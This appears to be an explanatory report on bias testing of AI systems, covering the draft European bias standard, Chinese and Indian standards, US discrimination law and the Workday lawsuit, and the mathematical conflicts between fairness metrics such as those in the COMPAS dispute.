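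At the time of its reply, the Commission had not cited any harmonised standard for the AI Act. It wasn't planning to write "common specifications", the Act's substitute for missing or inadequate standards. It said it would reconsider if the finished standards fell short, and that it could issue guidance in the meantime.

### The draft European standard on bias

The draft European standard prEN 18283, *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems*, is meant to answer these questions about bias. JTC 21 reviewed it at a workshop in January 2026 and hoped to send it to the Commission by June 15, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's (ETUC) *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). In July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, still listed it as under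 development. DIN, the German standards body, put a draft dated November 2026 on sale, according to its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The public summary covers bias in any data used to build or assess a system, and bias from design choices such as the choice of algorithm. It doesn't specify a metric, a minimum group size or a pass mark. The word "measures" in the title could mean measurements or steps to reduce bias. The standard seems unlikely to set a single pass mark, because it has to cover CV screening, credit scoring and many other uses.

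The summary includes bias that is "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification", but it also places the standard "in the context of the AI Act". Article 10 of the Act requires providers to look for bias likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, whether or not they regard it as unwanted. A provider could read the summary's first phrase as permission to decide for itself which disparities matter, but a standard that let it use its specification to avoid the Article 10 duty should fail the Commission's check.

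The Commission's criteria for that check make a bias standard hard to write. A harmonised standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices and should avoid interpreting the law, and its tests should be reproducible and objectively verifiable. If prEN 18283 set a maximum gap in selection rates, it would come close to interpreting what discrimination is, but if it let each provider choose the maximum, two providers could test the same system and reach opposite conclusions. The drafters may settle for a procedure that auditors could at least repeat, in which the provider chooses a metric, explains why it suits the use, sets a threshold before testing and reports the result.

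The draft could become final without much revision. CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures in October 2025 to speed up the delayed standards. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), they can skip the final vote and leave the comments for the next edition if the enquiry result is positive. The law firm CMS reports that the fast-tracked drafts include those on datasets and bias.

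Quick approval isn't guaranteed, though. The related draft on quality management drew 1,288 comments and failed to get enough support in its enquiry, which closed in January 2026, but by July it had been published as a standard, EN 18286.

### How the other standards fit in

prEN 18284 is a companion draft on datasets. It defines metrics and methods for qualities such as completeness, correctness and representativeness, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI*. Roughly speaking, a provider would use prEN 18284 to check whether its test data contains enough applicants over 50, and prEN 18283 to check whether the system treats them differently. The two overlap, since a gap in the data can cause a gap in the results.

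ISO/IEC TR 24027, one of two earlier international documents, describes techniques for measuring bias at every stage of a system's life. Europe adopted it unchanged as CEN-CENELEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2023). The techniques include demographic parity (also called statistical parity) and equalised odds, which compares groups' true-positive and false-positive rates. Because the document is a technical report, it does not require any of these techniques.

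ISO/IEC TS 12791 covers how to treat bias. The European edition, CEN-CENELEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024), includes clauses on consulting stakeholders, setting acceptance criteria at the start, testing data and models, and re-evaluating a system when outside conditions change. It also has a clause on pre-trained models, which matters for tools that run on another developer's model. As a technical specification, it is more demanding than a technical report but still provisional. European members approved it in October 2024 for an initial three years, so unless they renew it or convert it into a full European standard, it will lapse shortly before the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems begin.

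IEEE 7003-2024 is a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional association. It requires developers to keep a "bias profile", a running record of the people a system could affect, the biases the developers considered and the reasons for their choices. Developers also have to watch for changes in the data after release. Like the ISO documents, the standard prescribes a process but sets no universal limit on disparities.

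The ISO and IEEE documents can help a provider design a bias test, but following them doesn't create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, so a provider can't rely on them to show that the test was good enough. The Commission has already rejected one ISO standard, on AI management systems, as a way of meeting the Act's quality management requirement, partly because the standard uses "risk" in a different sense from the Act.

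### Standards that do set numbers

China has been much more willing to set pass marks. Its national standard on basic security requirements for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. It developed from TC260-003, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024, and keeps that document's method of question banks and pass rates. The 2024 document lists 31 risks, including nine kinds of discriminatory content, which cover ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation, health and other discrimination.

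| Test in TC260-003 | Size of question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model produce unsafe content? | 2,000 questions, with at least 50 for each kind of discrimination | 1,000 | at least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Does it refuse questions it should refuse? | 500 | 300 | at least 95% refused |
| Does it answer questions it should answer? | 500, including questions on gender, age and ethnicity | 300 | at most 5% refused |

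The last test is a sensible addition, since a model could otherwise avoid every discriminatory answer by refusing to discuss women or minorities. But the 90% pass mark applies to all 31 risks together. Suppose a bank of 2,000 questions has 50 on each of the nine kinds of discrimination, or 450 in all. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 225 of them. A model could fail 90 of those, or 40%, and still pass with 91% if it answered everything else acceptably.

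These tests also rely on an assessor to read an answer and decide whether it is discriminatory, whereas a New York audit compares outcomes between groups. A language model that never writes an offensive sentence could pass these tests and still give lower scores to CVs with women's names.

India's telecom standard, TEC 57050:2023, is closer to a bias audit. The Telecommunication Engineering Centre, a government body, published it as a voluntary standard for assessing and rating the fairness of AI systems. The assessor rates the risk of bias, sets thresholds for the fairness metrics, and then tests the system against them. From the results, the assessor calculates a bias index for each protected characteristic, such as sex, and combines the indices into one fairness score for the system.

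A buyer can compare two fairness scores more easily than two long technical reports. But the score depends on which metrics and characteristics the assessor included, and a good result for sex can partly offset a bad one for caste. The separate indices are therefore more useful than the overall score for deciding whether a particular group is at risk. The Indian approach shows that a standard can prescribe a calculation without imposing the same threshold on every system.

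### Should standards bodies settle questions of discrimination law?

European lawmakers left these choices to engineers partly for practical reasons. Legislation is slow to change, while a standard can follow the technology more closely and give companies something definite to comply with. Davis and Schmidt (2025) accept these advantages in *Standardised bias?*. The Commission adds that the work needs technical expertise, much of it found in industry, and that companies are the main users of the standards. It also notes that officials review the finished standard, and that the European Parliament or any member state can formally object to it.

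Davis and Schmidt nevertheless doubt that a technical committee can resolve what bias means, because experts disagree about it and the right answer depends on how a system is used. They warn that a standard could be too vague to guide anyone or too rigid for the variety of AI systems and social values, though in July 2025 they thought there was still time to correct course. They also see a legitimacy problem, because the committee lacks a democratic mandate to decide the contested questions itself. If it instead waits for interested parties to agree, it may never finish. But they admit that criticising the arrangement is easier than finding a better one within the Act.

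The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominate the drafting, and asked the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients and the minutes of meetings. The Commission replied, citing a 2025 survey, that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the committee's experts.

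That survey is weaker evidence than it sounds. ETUC received 146 responses from 195 eligible participants and warns that they may not be representative. If the 49 people who didn't answer all worked for industry, a bare majority of respondents would be 38% of the whole committee. Some "independents" may also be consultants with industry clients, which is why the complainant wanted disclosure. A head count also doesn't measure influence, since a large company can pay someone to attend every meeting. The EU funds consumer groups, trade unions and small businesses to take part, but the Commission acknowledges that the cost and length of the process still limit their participation.

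The EU's Court of Justice has treated harmonised standards as part of EU law since 2016, and in 2024 it found an overriding public interest in access to them. The Commission argues that this public interest applies only after a standard is cited in the Official Journal, and that releasing minutes or working papers would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, noted that the Court hadn't decided whether the public interest extends to drafting documents.

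Anjinho closed the inquiry on November 25, 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's summary of the decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), Anjinho credited the Commission with meaningful review of the standards and efforts to involve civil society, but urged it to press the standards bodies for more transparency.

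The Commission's safeguards would probably catch a bias standard that plainly contradicts the law. They are less suited to a choice between two defensible, lawful metrics that favour different people. Engineers are well placed to specify how to calculate an error rate and how large a sample it needs, but how much disadvantage a group should have to bear is a political and legal question. If a standard sets that limit, the public should be able to see who proposed it and why. The fast track makes this scrutiny harder, because objections raised in the enquiry may have to wait for the second edition while providers already rely on the first.

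## What legal weight does a bias test carry in the United States?

A bias test can matter in American law in three ways. It can be a requirement, as under New York City's Local Law 144, which bars employers from using a covered tool without an audit. It can be a defence, if an employer accused of discrimination can avoid or reduce liability by showing that it tested properly. Or it can be evidence, which either side in a discrimination case can use and the court can weigh as it sees fit.

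As of late 2026, a bias test in the United States serves mostly as evidence. Colorado repealed a much broader set of duties before they took effect. In California, an employer can use testing to support its defence, but testing doesn't guarantee that the defence will succeed. Federal agencies have largely stopped pursuing the kind of case in which test results matter most, but job applicants can still bring such cases.

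### Colorado's repealed duty

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required developers and deployers of high-risk AI in hiring, lending, housing, health care and several other fields to take reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. Deployers would also have had to run risk management programmes and complete impact assessments, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) by EPIC, a privacy campaign group that supports such laws. An employer that had never counted outcomes by group would have found it hard to show reasonable care.

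Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the act in April 2026, arguing that parts of it violated free speech and equal protection, and the Justice Department moved to join the case. On May 14, 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, which replaced the act before it took effect.

The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027. It covers software whose output is more than a trivial factor in a decision about someone's job, loan, home or similar opportunity, and affects the outcome. Its main duties are:

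- The developer tells deployers what the software is for, what kinds of data trained it, and what its known limitations are.
- The developer notifies deployers of any update likely to change the software's outputs or performance in a way that matters for its intended use.
- The deployer tells people that it uses the software. If the decision goes against them, it explains the software's role within 30 days and how to request details such as the version number.
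- On request, the deployer offers a review by a trained person with the power to change the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

None of this requires anyone to measure a selection rate. A developer would probably have to disclose any disparity it found as a known limitation, but it has nothing to disclose if it never tested for one. Human review is a poor substitute for testing because the reviewer sees one application at a time. A reviewer might notice that the software misread a candidate's work history, but not that it recommends women 20% less often than men.

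One testing duty still applies in Colorado under a statute separate from the new law. That statute prohibits insurers from discriminating unfairly in their use of algorithms and outside consumer data, and rules under it require them to check for such discrimination as far as practicable. It covers their insurance business but not their hiring.

Employers and vendors in Colorado remain liable under the state's ordinary discrimination laws, and complying with SB 26-189 is not a defence. Courts will divide the fault between the two, and a vendor generally can't use a contract to make the employer pay for the vendor's share. This gives vendors a financial reason to test their products even without a duty to do so. SB 26-189 also requires developers to keep version identifiers and change logs for at least three years, which could help show whether a vendor's test covered the version that rejected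 an applicant.

### What California says about a test's quality and age

The California Civil Rights Council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025) announced rules on automated decisions in employment, effective October 1, 2025. The rules prohibit employers from using automated systems that discriminate on a protected ground. They also make evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to both a discrimination claim and any available defence.

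The clause, quoted in the law firm Manatt's *California Regulates AI In The Workplace*, lists the "quality, efficacy, recency, and scope" of the testing, the results, and the employer's response to them. It sets no metric, minimum sample size or maximum age, so a court has to decide whether a test was good enough and recent enough for the case before it.

Suppose an employer tests a CV-scoring tool in January, the vendor replaces the underlying model in June, and the tool rejects an applicant in September. The January audit would still be recent enough under New York's one-year limit. In California, the applicant could argue that the audit deserves little weight because it tested a different model. A two-year-old test of a tool that hasn't changed might be better evidence, provided that similar people are still applying.

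The clause only makes testing relevant evidence, although the lawyers Waddell, Rosenquist and colleagues (2025) say in *California Approves Landmark AI Employment Regulations* that the rules "require anti-bias testing". An employer whose tool treats everyone fairly doesn't violate this clause by failing to test the tool, but the missing test could hurt the employer if someone sues.

The employer's response to the results matters too. A company that finds an impact ratio of 0.65 and changes nothing has created a record that it knew about the problem. In California, a lack of testing can also count against the employer, even though a cautious lawyer might advise against testing to avoid creating such a record. Employers must keep records on these systems for at least four years, so a later plaintiff has a reasonable chance of finding out what the employer knew.

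Connecticut's SB 5 takes a similar approach. Since October 1, 2026, an employer there can't defend itself by saying that software made the decision, as Mills (2026) explains in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. The state's human rights commission may consider anti-bias testing when it evaluates a claim, but testing doesn't guarantee the employer protection. The signed text of Colorado's new law contains no "reasonable care" duty, although Mills reports that it does.

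### Do California's auditor laws reach bias audits?

In September 2026 California's governor signed two laws about those who check AI systems. AB 1405 provides for a registry of AI auditors. SB 813 deals with independent verification organisations, outside bodies that check AI against agreed requirements.

Their effect on employment bias audits is likely to be indirect. The civil rights rules came first, and their testing clause doesn't require the auditor to be registered or verified. An employer can offer tests by its own staff, the vendor or an outside firm. A court might take registration or verification as a sign of quality, but neither would show that the auditor chose a suitable metric or counted enough people. A registered auditor's report on last year's model would also be weak evidence about this year's.

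### How a test becomes evidence

The main federal law on job discrimination is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court decided that the law applies to practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". Duke Power required a high school education or a passing score on an intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black workers disproportionately, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. The Court ruled against the company even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate.

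Congress wrote a procedure for these adverse-impact cases into Title VII in 1991:

1. The applicant shows that a particular employment practice causes an adverse impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less adverse impact.

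A bias audit is most useful at the first step of a disparate-impact case. The 1989 *Wards Cove* ruling, which Congress left in place on this point, requires the applicant to identify the specific practice responsible for the disparity. An audit of the tool's own recommendations is therefore better evidence than an audit of final hires, because recruiters and interviewers also influence who gets hired.

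The second step calls for validation evidence, which a bias audit doesn't provide. At the third step, the applicant needs to compare the tool with an alternative. Suppose the vendor also sells a version with an impact ratio of 0.85 that predicts job performance equally well. The applicant could argue that the employer should have switched to that version, but would need bias and accuracy results for both versions to prove it.

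### The federal retreat

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to give adverse-impact enforcement low priority. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed adverse-impact liability from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. In June 2026, the EEOC adopted an enforcement plan that prioritises intentional discrimination, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the Federal Trade Commission also gave up adverse-impact cases in August.

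The fullest legal argument for the retreat is *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), which the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issued on June 9. The EEOC's chair had requested the opinion from the office, which advises the executive branch on the law. The office concluded that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects without regard to the employer's likely intent. In its view, a disparity should matter only as evidence of intentional discrimination.

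They propose reading all three steps more favourably to employers. At the first step, the applicant would have to show, from the initial complaint onwards, that the practice itself caused the disparity. At the second, the employer would only have to show that the practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. At the third, the applicant would need specific evidence of an available alternative that works equally well.

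The second change would weaken bias tests the most. For example, a hiring tool might mark applicants down for living far from the office, because people with long commutes tend to quit sooner. If few Black applicants live nearby, the tool could have an impact ratio of 0.5. The employer would need solid evidence that the score is related to the job under the 1978 guidelines, but a plausible business reason would probably be enough under the memo's reading, whatever the ratio.

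Courts don't have to accept this reading. Zheliabovskii (2026) points out in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* that the opinion doesn't change Title VII and that individuals can still sue over adverse impact. Djuric (2026) adds in *US federal*, a note for the law firm DLA Piper, that the opinion isn't binding and can't shield employers from liability. But applicants may now have to pay for cases that a federal agency might once have investigated and brought for them.

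TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* reports that the commissioners voted 2–1 on December 8, 2026 to rescind the 1978 guidelines, including the four-fifths rule, while adverse-impact liability under Title VII remained. Courts can still consider impact ratios and statistical significance, but employers will no longer have an official federal threshold to aim for.

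### Should employers be liable for effects they didn't intend?

The case for liability starts from *Griggs*, in which the Supreme Court reasoned that Congress had aimed the law at consequences as well as motives. An unnecessary barrier keeps qualified people out of work whether or not the employer meant it to. Motive is also hard to prove. Hill (2026) reports in *DOJ Deems EEOC Protection Against Worker Discrimination Is Unconstitutional* that civil rights advocates fear the 2026 memo will make it harder for Black workers and others to prove discrimination.

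Hiring software strengthens this argument. A model can learn a past recruiter's preferences from old hiring records without anyone at the employer knowing. If the law required proof of intent, an applicant disadvantaged by the model might have nobody to hold responsible.

Opponents point out that Title VII prohibits discrimination "because of" race, sex and other characteristics. They read this as requiring equal treatment but not equal results. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that nearly every job qualification affects some group more than another, so an employer that fears lawsuits has a reason to adjust its decisions until its results are equal across groups. That would mean treating individuals differently because of their race, which the law was supposed to stop.

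Their main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven gave its firefighters a promotion exam, white candidates did better than others, and the city discarded the results for fear of an adverse-impact suit. The Supreme Court held that discarding them was illegal because the city lacked a strong basis for thinking it would lose such a suit. The case shows that employers sometimes respond this way, but not how often they do so or how often they replace a bad test with a better one.

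Supporters can reply that an employer may keep a procedure with an adverse impact if it is related to the job, so the law doesn't require equal results across groups. Opponents can answer that proving job-relatedness is expensive and uncertain, so many employers will find it safer to equalize the results.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about how demanding the second step should be. If employers need strong evidence of job-relatedness, some will avoid useful selection methods or quietly hire by race. If any rational purpose is enough, employers will have less reason to do either, but they can exclude many qualified people for very little benefit. People also disagree about what makes discrimination wrong. Those who think the wrong lies in the employer's motive will find the memo's reading natural, but those who object to needless exclusion will think it overlooks the main problem.

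### Can an employer safely act on its results?

Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the memo has left employers unsure whether to keep testing their hiring procedures for unintentional bias. The risk comes more from how an employer responds to a disparity than from measuring it. The Office of Legal Counsel considers even a race-neutral change intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. California, meanwhile, considers how the employer responded to its test.

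Suppose an employer in California finds a ratio of 0.65 and switches to a version of its tool with a smaller disparity. The switch could help the employer defend itself if a Black applicant sues under state law, but a white applicant could use records of the test and the switch to argue that the employer changed the tool because of race.

The conflict is limited because in *Ricci* the Supreme Court left employers free to consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. An employer therefore faces less legal risk if it tests a tool before using it and removes inputs that don't help predict job performance. Raising some applicants' scores because of their race, or discarding results after people have relied on them, is much riskier.

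State law in California, Connecticut and Illinois gives employers a strong reason to keep testing. Since January 1, 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in employment decisions if it has a discriminatory effect, according to Mills. A national employer can't base its plans on federal policy alone, because applicants in these states can rely on state law.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

The largest current dispute over hiring software shows how hard it can be to get usable evidence. Derek Mobley says employers using Workday's AI tools rejected him for more than 100 jobs. He sued Workday, the vendor, in a federal court in California. The discrimination claims cover race, sex, age and disability.

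On May 16, 2025, the court provisionally allowed other applicants to join the age claim against Workday as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026, Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss claims against the company (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). Workday had argued that California's civil rights laws don't apply. At a hearing, Lin called that position "odd" for a company based in the state (Law360, *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*).

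On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the court to break up the age group and to refuse the nationwide classes the plaintiffs want for all four kinds of discrimination. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both filings, which give only the company's side. Workday says it made none of the hiring decisions. It says the case involves three features, built by two companies and trained on different data, and that each customer switches them on and configures them for itself. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened most of the 15,000.

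If Workday is right that results differ between customers, there is good reason not to treat the applicants as a single group, and equally good reason not to rely on a single audit that pools all of a vendor's customers.

Workday also makes a weaker argument when it points out that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and from nearly 500 that hadn't. Most applicants for most jobs are turned down or hear nothing, so similar experiences are likely even if the software discriminates. A useful comparison would need the success rates of older and younger applicants at both sets of employers.

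Nobody has compared older applicants with younger ones, because the data the plaintiffs obtained doesn't include applicants' ages. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age and declined to give an opinion on causation. The 15,000 people who joined the case can supply their ages, but federal age discrimination law protects only people aged 40 and over, so the group includes no younger applicants for comparison.

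The court has not decided whether the software discriminated against anyone. It will hear both of Workday's requests on March 9, 2027. If it breaks up the group, anyone still pursuing an age claim will have to sue individually. Few rejected applicants could afford a statistical expert, and one employer's hiring for one job may involve too few people for the expert to reach a conclusion.

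## Why can a system be fair by one metric and unfair by another?

New York City prescribes a bias metric, while the EU lets the provider of an AI system choose one. The choice can decide the result of an audit. When two groups have different base rates, an imperfect system can't equalize predictive values, false-positive rates and false-negative rates across them all at once. It can therefore be fair by one of these metrics and unfair by another, and its defenders and critics can both cite correct calculations.

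### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known example comes from American criminal justice, where analysts can later check how many predictions came true. Northpointe, a software company, developed COMPAS, which scores defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend. Broward County, Florida, used the scores mainly to help decide whom to release before trial.

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained two years of the county's scores and matched them to criminal records. It counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, and any score above 4 as a "higher risk" rating. The counts in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* give these rates:

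| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (share who reoffended) | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| False-positive rate (non-reoffenders rated higher risk) | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False-negative rate (reoffenders rated low risk) | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Predictive value (people rated higher risk who reoffended) | 63.0% | 59.1% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased because Black defendants who didn't reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a higher-risk rating. Northpointe replied that a tool is fair if its ratings mean the same thing for both groups. By that standard COMPAS did reasonably well, since the predictive values for the two groups were only four percentage points apart.

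The gap in error rates was still large at a cut-off of 7, though some critics thought that a cut-off of 4 was too low. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identified a more serious problem, a mistake in how the journalists had assembled their data. The mistake raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it changes the predictive values but has little effect on the false-positive and false-negative rates, because analysts calculate each of those among people with the same true outcome.

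### Why the error rates had to differ

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained the dispute with an identity that connects the four rates in the table. Write p for a group's base rate, PPV for the predictive value, and FPR and FNR for the false-positive and false-negative rates. In a group of N people:

```
true positives  = N × p × (1 − FNR)

PPV = true positives / (true positives + false positives)
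so  false positives = true positives × (1 − PPV)/PPV

FPR = false positives / (N × (1 − p))
    = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)
```

If PPV and FNR are the same for two groups, only the term p/(1 − p) can differ, and it grows with the base rate. Take a system with a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3 for both groups, and 1,000 people in each:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.5 | 0.2 |
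| Truly positive people | 500 | 200 |
| True positives | 350 | 140 |
| All people marked positive | 500 | 200 |
| False positives | 150 | 60 |
| Truly negative people | 500 | 800 |
| False-positive rate | 0.30 | 0.075 |

A designer could lower group A's false-positive rate to 0.075 while keeping the PPV at 0.7, but the system would then find only 17.5% of the truly positive people in group A, compared with 70% in group B. Alternatively, the designer could raise group B's false-positive rate to 0.30 and keep the FNR at 0.3. Only 37% of group B's positive results would then be correct.

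The same arithmetic applies to COMPAS. If its ratings had had the same predictive value and false-negative rate for white defendants as for Black defendants, the false-positive rate for white defendants would have been 27.5%, still 17 points lower than the rate for Black defendants. Northpointe couldn't have removed the gap just by making its ratings equally reliable for both groups.

The identity doesn't show that the base rates are right, though. The data record arrests, and police may arrest Black and white people at different rates for the same behaviour. Policing could therefore explain part of the difference in base rates.

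### The same conflict with scores

The identity concerns yes-or-no ratings. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem for scores that estimate a probability. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: among people with a score of 0.6, 60% are truly positive, and this holds in each group separately.
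- Balance for the positive class: truly positive people have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: truly negative people have the same average score in both groups.

A score can satisfy all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts everyone's outcome perfectly. Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, give a proof that takes only a few lines. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate. Suppose truly positive people have an average score of x in both groups, and truly negative people an average of y. Then:

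```
group A:   p_A = p_A × x + (1 − p_A) × y
group B:   p_B = p_B × x + (1 − p_B) × y

subtract:  p_A − p_B = (p_A − p_B) × (x − y)
```

If the base rates differ, x − y must equal 1. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so every truly positive person has a score of 1 and every truly negative person a score of 0.

Equal base rates make it possible to satisfy all three conditions but don't guarantee it. The simplest way to satisfy them is to give everyone the same score, which is useless for choosing between people. A company might also try to create equal base rates by resampling its data. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes an experiment in which Sariola and colleagues tried this on hiring data. The usual measures suggested parity, but an absolute disparity of about 10% remained when the researchers used data from an audit study.

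Kleinberg and colleagues point out that their theorem holds no matter how someone arrives at the scores. An employer that replaced its software with human recruiters would face the same conflict.

### Equal selection rates conflict with equal error rates too

Hiring audits mostly use selection rates, which played little part in the COMPAS argument. If two groups have the same true-positive rate (TPR) and the same false-positive rate, the difference between their selection rates is:

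```
selection-rate gap = (TPR − FPR) × (p_A − p_B)
```

With unequal base rates, this gap is zero only if the system recommends unqualified people as often as qualified ones.

Equal selection rates also guarantee some mistakes when the share of qualified people differs between groups. Suppose 50% of group A and 20% of group B are qualified, and a tool recommends 35% of each. It must reject at least 15 qualified people in every 100 from group A and recommend at least 15 unqualified people in every 100 from group B. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) cites a general result of this kind. An employer might reasonably accept these mistakes if it suspects that its measure of "qualified" is unfair to group B.

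These ideas had precedents before 2016. According to Smola and Smola, researchers in the 1960s and 1970s proposed several definitions of fairness for educational and employment tests and showed that the definitions couldn't all hold at once.

Adding more metrics doesn't solve the problem, because a system can satisfy any finite list of fairness criteria and still violate another. Smola and Smola prove this for any two groups whose data differ in some way, even if their base rates are equal. The violated criterion may be one that nobody has a moral reason to care about, so the theorem doesn't make particular tests pointless. But it is a good reason to distrust a certificate that simply calls a system "fair".

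### Is approximate fairness good enough?

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, reply that practitioners rarely need exact equality. They divided the metrics into steps of one percentage point and counted the combinations that the identity allows. The count rose from 3,640 when the two groups had to match exactly to 199,314 when they could differ by up to 10 points on each metric. These combinations are possible sets of numbers rather than working models.

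Even with the COMPAS base rates, a tool could keep the gaps between Black and white defendants within five percentage points on three metrics at once. If its predictive values were 63% for Black and 58% for white defendants, and it found 48% of Black and 53% of white reoffenders, its false-positive rates would be about 30% and 25%. But it would miss about half of all reoffenders, and this arithmetic doesn't establish whether anyone could build such a tool.

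Bell and colleagues also searched five real data sets for selections of people that would approximately satisfy all three constraints. In New York employment data, with base rates of 44% for women and 49% for men, they found such a selection regardless of how many people were selected. They found none for a German exam in Ukraine, with base rates of 27% for rural pupils and 9% for urban pupils. They also found none when they compared the sexes on a Ukrainian-language exam, although the base rates, 4% and 11%, were much closer together. The search used people's true outcomes, which a real system doesn't know in advance. It can therefore show that no fair selection exists, but when it does find one, a model may not be able to learn to make that selection.

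Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, calculate how much unfairness a designer has to distribute. Their result applies to scores that are calibrated for the population as a whole:

```
miscalibration within groups + imbalance between groups
  = mean squared error × (group's share of truly positive people
                          − its share of truly negative people)
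```

The terms on the left are weighted averages. Among the Black and white defendants in the COMPAS data, 66% of those who reoffended and 55% of those who did not were Black, so the bracket is about 0.12. Halving the mean squared error would halve the total. An adjustment that leaves accuracy unchanged can only move unfairness from one metric to another, and one that reduces accuracy increases the total.

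This is a strong argument for collecting better data before adjusting scores. But unfairness in opposite directions can cancel out in the total, so a small total doesn't prove that every gap is small.

### Choosing the metric by the harm

Another reply is that the metrics correspond to different moral questions, and a given decision may raise only one of them. A judge who reads a risk score wants to know how likely the person in court is to reoffend, which depends on the score's predictive value. A defendant who would not reoffend has more reason to care about the false-positive rate.

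*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) matches metrics to decisions. If a screening test only triggers a second look, the main harm is missing someone, so equal false-negative rates may matter most. If a prediction can put someone in jail, equal false-positive rates matter more. Doctors who apply one threshold to a clinical score need the score to be calibrated.

Which error does more harm also depends on what the label leads to. Chouldechova notes that some risk tools direct people to help, so a "high risk" label can be a benefit. A false negative may then do more harm than a false positive.

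This approach settles some disputes but not the COMPAS one, where judges needed reliable scores and defendants had a claim not to be jailed by mistake. Hiring can also raise several questions at once. A qualified applicant wants an equal chance of being recognised, an employer wants recommendations it can trust, and a group that employers have long excluded may want a fair share of the jobs. Chouldechova describes fairness as a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one.

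### Can error rates differ without any bias?

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argue in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that unequal error rates are poor evidence of discrimination. They weigh the harm of detaining someone, c, against the benefit of preventing a violent crime, b, so detention is worthwhile when the person's risk of committing such a crime is at least c/b. A threshold of 25% means society is willing to detain four people to prevent one violent crime. Applying the same threshold to everyone treats people with the same risk equally.

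Error rates can still differ when the scores are exactly right. Suppose, for example, that everyone's risk of reoffending is either 60% or 20%, and a court detains anyone whose risk is above 50%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with 60% risk, all detained | 50 | 20 |
| People with 20% risk, all released | 50 | 80 |
| Detained people who would not reoffend | 20 | 8 |
| All people who would not reoffend | 60 | 72 |
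| False-positive rate | 33% | 11% |

The false-positive rate is three times as high in group A, even though the scores are accurate and the court applies the same threshold to everyone. Economists call this problem infra-marginality. A court could produce a similar gap by using a harsher threshold for group A, so we can't tell from the false-positive rates alone which explanation is right.

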